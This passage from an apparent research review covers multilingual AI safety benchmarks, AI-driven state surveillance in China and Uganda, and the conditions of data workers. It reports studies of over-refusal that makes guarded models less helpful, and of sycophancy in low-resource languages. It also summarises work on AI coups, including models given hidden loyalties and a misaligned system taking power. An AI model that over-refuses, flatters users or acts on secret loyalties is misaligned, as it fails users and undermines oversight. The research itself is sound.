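| Conversations | 93.3 | 97.0 |

UbuntuGuard released the Hausa policy documents even though they had failed. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that treating languages equally can still produce unequal quality. The comparison supports this, and the good score for Hausa conversations suggests the problem is fixable. But the comparison covers only one dataset, and the automatic measure may be less reliable in Hausa. It also doesn't show how much a badly translated policy document weakens a guardrail.

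Onuoha and colleagues also checked which harms the datasets cover. "Native" in this table means that people wrote the material in that language, and each cell gives the best material available:

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
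| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Misinformation | Machine-generated or translated | Native | Translated |

Self-harm is the most worrying gap. People often talk about suicide indirectly, in expressions that a question translated from English is unlikely to contain. A developer could not use any of the datasets to check whether a chatbot recognises such expressions in Hausa.

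The native material available in each language depends on what local researchers choose to study as well as on how much text exists. In the table, Swahili has native material on misinformation because researchers had collected Swahili tweets about an election, while French has none.

Labels on native material can also be unreliable. Only 6 of the 25 slices include a measure of agreement between labellers. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.75 on one Hausa slice but 0.13 on a Kenyan one. The Kenyan labellers were local fact-checkers, so Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the categories, designed for comparing countries, did not fit how Kenyans judge hostile speech.

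The audit acknowledges some weaknesses. Only one person rated each slice, with no check on whether a second rater would agree. The search for datasets relied on citations and targeted queries, so it probably missed some. These weaknesses affect the severity ratings more than the finding that a data folder is empty.

### What the safety institutes found in Kiswahili

Singapore's safety institute led the best-known official test of guardrails across languages in early 2025, with partners that included Kenya, Japan and Britain. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the test, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili. Each full set contained about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions.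 Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grades.

An answer counted as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. Guardrails in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The gap appeared in languages with a lot of text, such as Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, as well as in those with little. In Kiswahili and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Nonsense and invented content were more common in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu.

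These results are less alarming than some others. In a small Hausa test that Onuoha and colleagues examined, models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only about 40% in Hausa. One author wrote all 14 prompts per language for that test, and no native speaker reviewed them. The institutes' test was much larger, but it mixed harmless questions with harmful ones, so its overall score may understate the gap on the harmful ones. Vij and colleagues also warn that they ran the test only once per language, had few reviewers and used translated prompts, some of which still contained English names. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

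The institutes ran another joint test in July 2025, on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. The Kiswahili part had 156 tasks, including some fraud cases that Kenyans wrote. AI graders disagreed most with human graders in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi. This suggests that automatic grading may be least reliable where a shortage of human graders makes it attractive.

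Onuoha and colleagues point out that neither fraud nor leaks fall under any of the six harms in their table. A reader who hears that a government institute has tested agents in Kiswahili might wrongly assume that someone has checked how they respond to a suicidal user. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published since.

Singapore has also used human testers instead of translated prompts. In November and December 2024, its media regulator and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had more than 350 participants from nine countries probe four language models for stereotypes. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*, they used English and regional languages. Such exercises are good for discovering problems because participants can raise prejudices that no existing dataset contains. They are less suitable for comparing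 languages, because people in different countries ask different questions.

### Harms that translation misses

A translated test can completely miss harms such as caste prejudice in India. An American test of prejudice covers race, religion and sex. Translating it into Hindi adds no questions about Dalits, the people whom the caste system traditionally treated as untouchable. A model could get a perfect score and still describe someone with a Dalit surname as a cleaner without being told their job. It could do the same in English, which many Indians use at work, so better Hindi would not remove the prejudice. Tests designed around South Asian harms could measure how often this happens. Lemofouet and colleagues name one such test, IndicSafe.

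Some harms depend on local knowledge rather than prejudice. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B told Hausa users that toxic local products were safe for people. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as scammers who offer to cancel a payment plan at a cash machine and a rumour that shrimp and lemon juice together produce arsenic. A filter that lacks information about the cash-machine scam may classify the scammer's message as a routine one about a payment.

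*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios et al., 2026) tested whether models protect different groups equally in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Its benchmark, MiJaBench, has 43,961 requests for hateful text about 16 minority groups. An AI model wrote the requests, starting from separate English and Portuguese collections of hate speech because an insult can lose its meaning in translation. For example, a remark about watermelons can be racist in the United States but isn't offensive in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues then measured how often 14 other models refused the requests.

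A single model's refusal rate varied by up to 42% depending on which group the request was about. On average, models refused English requests about Black people 12 points more often than requests overall, and requests about disabled people 8 points less often. In Portuguese, these differences were 5 and 4 points. Brito and colleagues think that models have learned to protect the groups most prominent in American debate, and that those priorities carry over to Brazilian users.

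The similar order in the two languages is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly, and the two collections differ in more than language. Women also ranked below average in English but slightly above it in Portuguese. Even so, the MiJaBench results are a reason not to treat English as the standard for other languages, because disabled people were poorly protected in English too.

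### When protection is weaker and answers are worse

Guardrails can make a model less useful, for example by causing it to mistake a harmless question for a dangerous one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured whether this loss of usefulness differs between languages. The study compared four models with copies that had no working guardrails. Each model and its copy answered harmless questions that sounded sensitive, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful.

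The judge generally preferred the unguarded copy more often in the other five languages than in English, so the guardrails reduced usefulness more for speakers of those languages, and in most cases protected them less. Refusals explained only part of the loss, because many guarded answers were also less practical or less complete. Making a model refuse more often in a neglected language could therefore leave its speakers with worse help.

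Models may also agree too readily with users, a fault known as sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They gave each model an opinion and two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and checked which reply the model rated as more likely. In five languages almost absent from safety training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, models favoured agreement 11 to 36 percentage points more often than in high-resource languages. The gap was about as large for dangerous subjects, such as illegal activities, as for harmless ones.

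The problem was worse where models split words into more fragments, which fits the pre-training explanation. But the splitting also affects how the test calculates which reply is more likely, so the test itself may create some of this correlation. The test also doesn't show what the models would write themselves.

### What has improved

Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 replication which found that commercial models had largely overcome an early weakness in low-resource African languages, but that another weakness remained about as serious in those languages as in English. Figures from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current models. The remaining weakness looks more like a general failure of safety training than a language gap. Onuoha and colleagues partly attribute it to missing Hausa and Swahili data, although they acknowledge that they can't prove this. The similar results in English,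 which has far more data, make that explanation less convincing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) reported that tests for the most severe risks, advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, were still especially concentrated in English. The Forum considers this a security problem for everyone, since attackers can write in any language. A guardrail that is weak in Hausa could help an attacker anywhere, whereas a chatbot that misses a suicidal hint in Hausa endangers mainly Hausa speakers. Companies therefore have a stronger motive to fix the weak guardrail.

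The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognise the need for tests in under-represented languages and cultures. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, should show whether companies keep that commitment. Onuoha and colleagues advise developers to state in the card how many questions they used in each language, where the questions came from and who checked them, rather than rely on claims such as "evaluated in 14 languages". A separate score for each language would also prevent a good average from hiding a case like Vicuna's in Bengali.

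### Which remedies work?

The direct remedy is to collect safety examples from native speakers and use them to train a local guard model, a smaller model that checks messages for harmful content. Hsu and colleagues did this for Taiwanese Mandarin, adding AI-generated examples that people had verified. They compared their model, Breeze Guard, with IBM's Granite Guardian, a general model of similar size, on 400 local prompts. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed harms and false alarms. Breeze Guard scored 0.17 higher overall and 0.66 higher on scams, but slightly lower on English tests.

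Breeze Guard's gain on scams is very large, but Hsu and colleagues designed both the test and the training data around the same six risks, which favours their model. They also argue that a guard model needs cultural knowledge before its safety training begins. Breeze Guard started from a model already trained on a great deal of Taiwanese text. A similar guard model for Hausa would be harder to build because there is less text to train it on.

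Lemofouet and colleagues report similar successes elsewhere. SEALGuard, a guard model for South-East Asian languages, improved on Meta's LlamaGuard by 48% in stopping harmful prompts. Singapore's LionGuard 2 did better than commercial filters, though its developers found that crudely translated training data made it worse. Translation can still work well. For most low-resource languages, translating messages into English before checking them for toxic content worked better than using multilingual classifiers. In Hindi, training on 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. Translation therefore seems good enough for insults and threats that mean the same everywhere, while local scams and slurs need local examples.

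Cross-language training is cheaper, because developers don't need new examples for every language. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested it with two sizes of the Llama model whose guardrails others had disabled. They retrained each on examples of refusals in different sets of languages. This table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models then answered harmfully in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

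| Languages used in safety training | Number of examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| All 12 European languages in the study | 34,668 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| The same languages without English | 31,779 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is not enough. Their figures support this for the larger model, which still answered almost 20% of harmful requests in Slovenian after English-only training, but the smaller model did better with English alone than with all 12 languages. The multilingual training set also had 12 times as many examples, so the larger model may have benefited from the extra examples as well as the variety of languages. English-only training was still surprisingly effective in both models. However, all 12 languages are European, and the benefit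 may not extend to languages such as Hausa or Khmer.

Training can also protect groups that are missing from the training examples. Brito and colleagues retrained a small model to refuse hateful requests but left out every example about Native Americans. Its refusal rate for requests about that group still rose from 32% to 73%. They did not check whether the model also began to refuse harmless questions, a side effect that Yoon and colleagues measured.

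Other researchers change only the parts of a model that matter most for safety in a given language. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) recommends adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, which would suit universities and small companies with little computing power. It also recommends that communities help define which answers are harmful, since no technical adjustment can supply that judgement.

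These remedies are hard to rank because each team used its own languages, models and measures. The best choice probably depends on the harm. English-based training can provide much of the protection needed against requests that are dangerous everywhere, provided that the model knows the language of the request well. For scams, caste prejudice or indirect talk of suicide, somebody has to collect local examples first. Sarvam-M, an Indian model in the sycophancy study, illustrates the limits of targeted work. It had no overall gap between high-resource languages and low-resource ones such as Hindi and Tamil, but the largest gap of the six models in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

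Training a model on text in a new language can also weaken its existing guardrails, even if the text is harmless, according to a study that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed. A government that adapts an open-weight model to gain more independence therefore needs native speakers to retest it before a clinic or school relies on it.

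## How does AI strengthen state surveillance, and who studies it as a safety problem?

A model that can process Hausa well enough to give safe medical advice can also sort Hausa text messages for a security service. Most of the harms in the last section come from AI systems that fail, but surveillance can do its worst harm when the system works. In the invented example of the two districts, a better chatbot prevented the most injuries where safeguards were weakest. Better face recognition may do the most damage in such places, because little stops the police from using it against the government's critics.

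### What AI adds to older surveillance

Secret police have long followed people, opened their letters and kept files on them, but this work required many staff. AI makes much of it cheaper.

Face recognition software turns each face in a camera image into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for faces in a database. If two lists are similar enough, it raises an alert. The databases can be huge. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-eastern China, ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

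Even accurate software produces many false alerts when it searches a crowd. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan a million people a day, 10 of whom are wanted by the police. The software spots 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. That makes about 100 false alerts, so only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. Someone wrongly flagged may lose an hour if the police must soon justify an arrest to a judge, or months if the police can hold people without charge.

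AI also makes it easier to join records from separate systems. A camera shows where a car was, the vehicle register gives the owner's name, and a phone record shows who else was there. The campaign group Thraets points out in *Uganda is tracking its vehicles* (2026) that, over time, such records can reveal where people live, worship and protest.

Older surveillance systems mostly searched messages for keywords, which people could avoid by using slang. Language models can sort messages by meaning, translate them and summarise thousands at a time. They are worse at this in languages with little digital text, which may give speakers of those languages some privacy but also makes the models more likely to misclassify a joke as a threat.

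Finally, automation cuts the number of officers a government needs, which is why Abungu and colleagues expect AI to strengthen dictators.

### Protest and face recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* provides the best evidence that police buy AI to control protest and that it works. Beraja and fellow economists combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and makers of face recognition software. They then compared prefectures (cities with their surrounding areas) from one quarter to the next.

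They first found that local police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much figures vary), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

It was harder to find out whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy the most AI where people protest most, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside the government's control. They identified which weather conditions tended to produce unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether those conditions produced less unrest in prefectures that already had more police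 AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so conditions that would normally add 100 incidents would add about 75. In prefectures that had bought both AI and many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest either. This makes it less likely that prefectures that readily adopt new technology were simply calmer. But local governments chose where to install police AI, and they may have increased other forms of repression in the same places. The estimate is also imprecise. In the basic version, the margin of error is about as large as the effect, although it shrinks somewhat relative to the effect when the calculation adjusts for population differences.

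A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI therefore seems to have replaced some officers while creating work for others.

The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think repression has helped make China's AI industry competitive, but they don't claim that AI is the main reason for the country's political stability.

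### Who sells surveillance AI, and who buys it?

In a second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had the most (250), followed by the United States (215). For "smart city" systems, which connect cameras and other sensors to control rooms, China had 158 deals and Germany 124.

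The deals include a Huawei system in Laos, security equipment from the German company Bosch for a bridge in China, and Israeli technology sold to Brazil's federal police for use against drug smugglers. Steven Feldstein's 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, which the economists used as a starting point, also names IBM, Palantir and Cisco among the American suppliers and NEC among the Japanese ones.

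This table shows the average number of deals per buying country, among the 100 largest economies:

| | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, relative to what they buy in other advanced technologies such as robotics. In absolute terms, strong democracies buy more than twice as much surveillance AI.

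The stronger finding is that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, relative to its other high-technology exports. American sales did not show this pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest, while strong democracies did not. Elections tended to become less fair around the same time. This doesn't prove that the purchases made elections less fair, because a government that is cracking down may both buy cameras and harass the opposition.

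The data come from company announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing. American companies might keep quiet about selling to dictators, but Beraja and colleagues found similar results when they excluded American exports. The count also includes deals with private buyers, and some of the equipment may never have been used to watch citizens.

Phone-hacking software is a separate trade. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, names Pegasus (from the Israeli company NSO Group), Circles, and Remote Control System (from the Italian company Hacking Team) among the tools on offer to African governments. AI makes the stolen messages quicker to read, though such tools don't need it to break into a phone.

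### Smart cameras in eleven African countries

In March 2026, Britain's Institute of Development Studies published a survey of eleven African countries by members of the African Digital Rights Network. The governments had spent at least $2 billion on face recognition and vehicle tracking, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria had spent the most ($470 million), followed by Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million). The true total is certainly higher, because the researchers found no figures for two countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine.

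Most of the equipment is Chinese, though South Korean, Israeli and American companies supply some of it. The South China Morning Post names Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision as suppliers. Chinese banks often lend the money, as iAfrica's *AI Surveillance Spending Tops $2 Billion Across 11 African Nations* reports. Both China's export drive and African demand help explain the purchases. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) reports that African leaders buy Chinese systems because they are available, affordable and promising as a way to address real security problems.

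The evidence of political misuse varies in quality. In Mozambique, the researchers found smart cameras in places where the opposition is concentrated. This suggests political targeting, but these may also be busy districts where any police force would want cameras. In Zimbabwe, the evidence is that government critics fear face recognition. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the chapter on Algeria, told reporters that police had arrested many protesters but that nobody knew whether cameras had played a part. She argued that the possibility alone can keep people at home, which would mean that cameras can discourage protest even when their software barely works.

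### Uganda's cameras and number plates

Uganda's camera system began around 2014, when Huawei donated 20 cameras worth $750,000, according to Nation's *Across East Africa, Big Brother is watching your every move*. After gunmen killed a senior police officer in 2017, the government sped up its plans, and in 2018 it signed a $126 million contract with Huawei. About 5,000 cameras now send footage to 11 monitoring centres and a data hub at police headquarters in Kampala.

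Ugandan police said in 2019 that they were already using face recognition, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. In BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019), opposition leader Ingrid Turinawe called the CCTV system a tool to "track us, hunt us and persecute us". In August 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers spy on opponents, which Huawei denied.

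In November 2020 the police arrested two presidential candidates, and protests followed. Police officials then confirmed that the Huawei cameras had helped them trace some of the more than 836 people they arrested, according to a Quartz report held by the AI Incident Database. This evidence is firmer than for most countries because it comes from the police. But they didn't say how many people the cameras had identified, whether the software or an officer had recognised them, or what those people were alleged to have done.

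Critics of state surveillance sometimes claim more than they can prove. After Uganda's January 2026 election, photographs spread online that supposedly showed police using CCTV to track the opposition leader Bobi Wine. allAfrica's *No, These Photos Do Not Show Ugandan Police Using CCTV* traced one to a 2018 video and another to a training session on two-way radios.

A second system tracks vehicles. The government signed a $257 million deal with a Moscow company, Joint Stock Global Security, for digital number plates. Each installation also puts a tracking device with a SIM card inside the vehicle, and Thraets questions whether owners knew about or agreed to this. The chair of a parliamentary committee has confirmed that the plate itself cannot be tracked. The works ministry is now adding owners' phone numbers and email addresses to the vehicle register. It says it wants to reach people whose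 plates have been tampered with, which is a reasonable aim, but the added details also make location records far more revealing.

### What courts and data laws change

Uganda passed a data protection law in 2019 and has an office to enforce it. Thraets found no sign in the parliamentary hearings that anyone consulted the office before the vehicle system went live. No published rule specifies who may search the location data, how long the system keeps it or whether it records each search. Officials told MPs that the data stays in Uganda, but keeping it there does not restrict who can log in.

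According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*, Ugandan law also lets the government collect personal data and intercept communications in the name of national security. New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice criticises the lack of judicial oversight of the Huawei cameras.

A court order is useful only if the security forces obey it. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026 Ugandan security forces unlawfully seized at least five government critics, and that the army forced the country's largest independent media company to stop operating. In those conditions, a wrongly identified protester may have no lawyer or newspaper to turn to. The same false alert would do less harm in a country with quick bail hearings, though the harm could still be serious.

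Thraets wants the government to publish the contract and to write access rules into law, with a record of every search. Bulelani Jili, who studies surveillance at Georgetown University, is more cautious about legislation. He told iAfrica that governments have used new laws to make surveillance look legitimate and to prosecute people for what they post online. The two positions are compatible, because a law would restrict the police if it named who may search the data and let an independent auditor check, but would protect them if it only authorised the system. Some oversight is possible even now. In a parliamentary inquiry, Ugandan MPs have questioned ministers about the number-plate deal and asked how the Russian company got access to the police command centre.

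### Do the systems reduce crime?

Governments say they need these systems to fight crime and terrorism, and many citizens want more protection. In June 2026, after public alarm about kidnappings, robberies and murders, Ugandan security forces arrested more than 2,300 people around Kampala in two weeks, according to allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026).

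In 2021 four gunmen who had hidden their number plates fired 56 bullets into the car of the Ugandan minister Katumba Wamala, wounding him and killing his daughter. In October 2026 he told MPs that footage from the Huawei cameras had helped to identify the suspects, who are now on trial (Kimathi, 2026, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*). Another minister, Kahinda Otafiire, agreed that the cameras work but called the Russian number-plate system "useless".

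This is good evidence that cameras can help solve a crime, but it doesn't show whether they prevent crime. The *Annual Crime Report 2025* (2026) from Uganda's Ministry of Finance says that recorded cases fell by 10.2% in 2025, from 218,715 to 196,405, after a fall of 4.1% the year before. It attributes the fall partly to cameras, along with forensics, intelligence work and a new model that puts police in more sub-counties. The timing makes cameras less likely to be the main cause, because Huawei had completed about 85% of the installation around Kampala by August 2019, years before the fall accelerated. Recorded crime can also drop because people stop reporting it.

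The IDS researchers found no compelling evidence that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the eleven countries. They note that Zambia and Senegal bought it without facing a serious threat of either. This doesn't show that the systems fail, because hardly anyone seems to have tested them properly. Research on ordinary cameras is more encouraging. A 2019 review by Piza, Welsh and colleagues, covering 40 years of studies, mostly from Britain and the United States, found that cameras cut crime by about 13%. The benefit was clearest in car parks, and the cameras had no significant effect on violent crime.

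A government could test whether the software reduces crime by switching it on in some districts before others and comparing the change in crime. It should also test face recognition separately from the cameras. Detectives can look through footage after a shooting without software that checks every passer-by all day, so Katumba's case supports having cameras but is little evidence that Uganda needs the software too.

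### Future coups and surveillance in use now

AI safety organisations have done a good deal of work on how AI could concentrate power. The paper counts and company frameworks described earlier leave this work out, so they may overstate how much safety researchers neglect surveillance.

The best-known example is *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Like Abungu and colleagues, they start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, whom AI could replace.

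*AI-enabled coups* identifies three main dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone could give a model secret loyalties that others would struggle to detect. A few people could get exclusive access to systems that are exceptionally good at planning, weapons design or hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and established democracies are at risk too. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong argued that a leader who replaced people with AI would have few people left to control it, so a misaligned system could more easily take power for itself.

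This is clearly safety research on the abuse of state power, but it deals with AI that surpasses the best human experts. The police in Kampala use face recognition of a kind that has existed for years, and Uganda's president, in power since 1986, does not need a coup. A driver with a tracking device in the car needs a rule about who may look at the data and a court that will enforce it, and testing models for secret loyalties would provide neither.

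Both subjects rest on the assumption that AI reduces a ruler's dependence on people, which researchers can already test. The fall in police hiring in China is some evidence for it, but the effect was limited, and the police still needed people to interpret the software's output. Better figures on how many officers, analysts and informers a surveillance system replaces would help people worried about either future coups or present policing.

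Mainstream AI safety has neglected surveillance, and most of the research on systems already in use comes from outside the field. Economists produced the two large studies described above, and development researchers and human rights groups did most of the work on Africa. AI ethics researchers have also followed the subject. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) discussed Uganda's use of the Huawei cameras after the 2020 protests, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on work about Xinjiang and British police. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #8* (2026) opened with the IDS findings.

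### What AI companies forbid

AI companies watch for some of this misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom China has placed under intense surveillance. Others asked for plans to monitor social media. These requests show that officials saw a use for language models in combining records and reading messages, but they were requests for documents and don't show whether anyone built the tools.

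In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's willingness to accept this consequence counts against the idea that leading AI companies ignore surveillance. But the surveillance limit protected people in the United States, and Anthropic said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit did not help a Kenyan or Pakistani whose messages interest an American agency.

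Company rules also apply only to the company's own models. Huawei's cameras don't run on Claude or ChatGPT, and a security service can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails. Safety researchers could still help by testing whether models refuse surveillance requests as reliably in Arabic or Swahili as in English, or by designing search logs that the police cannot secretly alter. But for systems like Uganda's, the most important missing facts are how many searches the police make, whom they search for and how many searches end in an arrest. Outside researchers can't find this out in a laboratory, and the Ugandan police have not published it so far.

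## Is the treatment of data workers an AI safety problem?

An AI company that wants its model to refuse surveillance requests in Swahili needs people to write such requests and judge the model's answers. This is data work, meaning the paid labelling, rating and moderation of material that companies use to train and check AI systems. Technology companies outsource much of it to low-wage countries. Some data workers spend their days reading about rape and murder to help train filters that block such material.

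### What data workers do

Data workers contribute to a model mostly after pre-training. Some write questions and good answers for the model to imitate. Others rank the model's answers, and developers use the rankings to train it to give answers people prefer. Labellers sort text and images into categories such as hate speech or sexual abuse, and a smaller model learns from their labels to filter such content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, have to think up disturbing material as well as read it.

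Content moderators review what users post on social media. Their job is older than chatbots, but it overlaps with other data work. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* reports that moderators also train AI systems and check them for errors.

### One task, from OpenAI to Nairobi

The best-documented case is now several years old. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. OpenAI wanted a filter that could recognise violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and later built it into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, traced the money using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers:

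| | US dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | 12.50 |
| Take-home pay of a junior labeller | 1.32 to 1.44 |
| Take-home pay of a senior checker | Up to 2.00 |
| Take-home pay according to Sama | 1.46 to 3.74 |
| Minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi | 1.52 |

By Perrigo's figures, workers received at most 16% of the hourly fee. Sama replied that the fee also covered premises, benefits and team leaders, but it would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

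Responsibility was just as hard to trace. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama managed pay and counselling. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse material and see a counsellor one-on-one. The four workers said that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed. One labeller asked OpenAI's researchers in a document whether a story in which consent was ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the document contains no reply.

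Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI had separately asked it to collect sexual and violent images, some of them illegal. OpenAI called the request for illegal images a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work, and the others lost their jobs.

Sama employed its workers, but *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers find small tasks on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker, which treat them as independent providers. Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who interviewed platform workers for six years, mostly in Venezuela, describes a computing teacher called Rogelio who earned just over $2 on his first day. Rogelio and his son once earned $20 in a day from a better task, but it disappeared in early 2021. His weekly earnings then fell below one platform's $5 minimum for a payout, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que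 entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

### Pay and job security

Recent studies suggest that data workers in Kenya commonly earn $200 to $300 a month. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports this as the most common answer among 134 workers surveyed in December 2025, and gives the national average as $540. Workers who saw more graphic material did not earn more. The 57 respondents to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) earned an average of around $200 in the previous month. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover their living and working costs.

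Both surveys reached people through workers' organisations, so they may over-represent dissatisfied workers. But Sama's own figures support the surveys' findings. It raised its lowest Kenyan salary to about $238 a month in August 2025, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates employers. Fairwork considers this less than a living wage, because Sama's calculation left out food for workers' dependants.

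Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork had awarded some of the 2023 points for promises, and two years later it found too little evidence that Sama had kept 7 of the 24. Contracts had become clearer and better matched to the length of projects, but Sama still offered no permanent ones. Between projects, workers could be "benched", or left waiting without pay for a contract that might never come. Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, whom it recruited itself because Sama did not allow site visits or a company-wide survey.

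Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in April 2026 after Meta ended a large contract, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Platform workers can lose their income with even less warning. Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. According to Infobae, Scale AI said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers never received it.

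Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites evidence from outside Kenya, a Fairwork survey of more than 700 workers on 15 platforms. No platform did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation.

### Psychological injury

A Nairobi psychiatrist assessed 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators suing Meta and Sama, and classed 81% of those assessed as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). They had volunteered for the assessment and were seeking compensation, so the figure can't be generalized to all moderators.

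Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, found much less distress at an international company that moderates entertainment content. Of its roughly 200 moderators, mostly in Asia, 160 responded to the survey. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% had scores associated with clinical depression. But only 29% saw distressing material every day, whereas the Kenyan psychiatrist described daily exposure to murders, suicides and child abuse. Moderators in the survey who saw distressing material daily were more distressed than those who saw it weekly or monthly, so exposure may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

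Counselling seems to help only partly. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from other people's suffering), but their overall distress was not significantly lower. Those who doubted the service was confidential were worse off on every measure.

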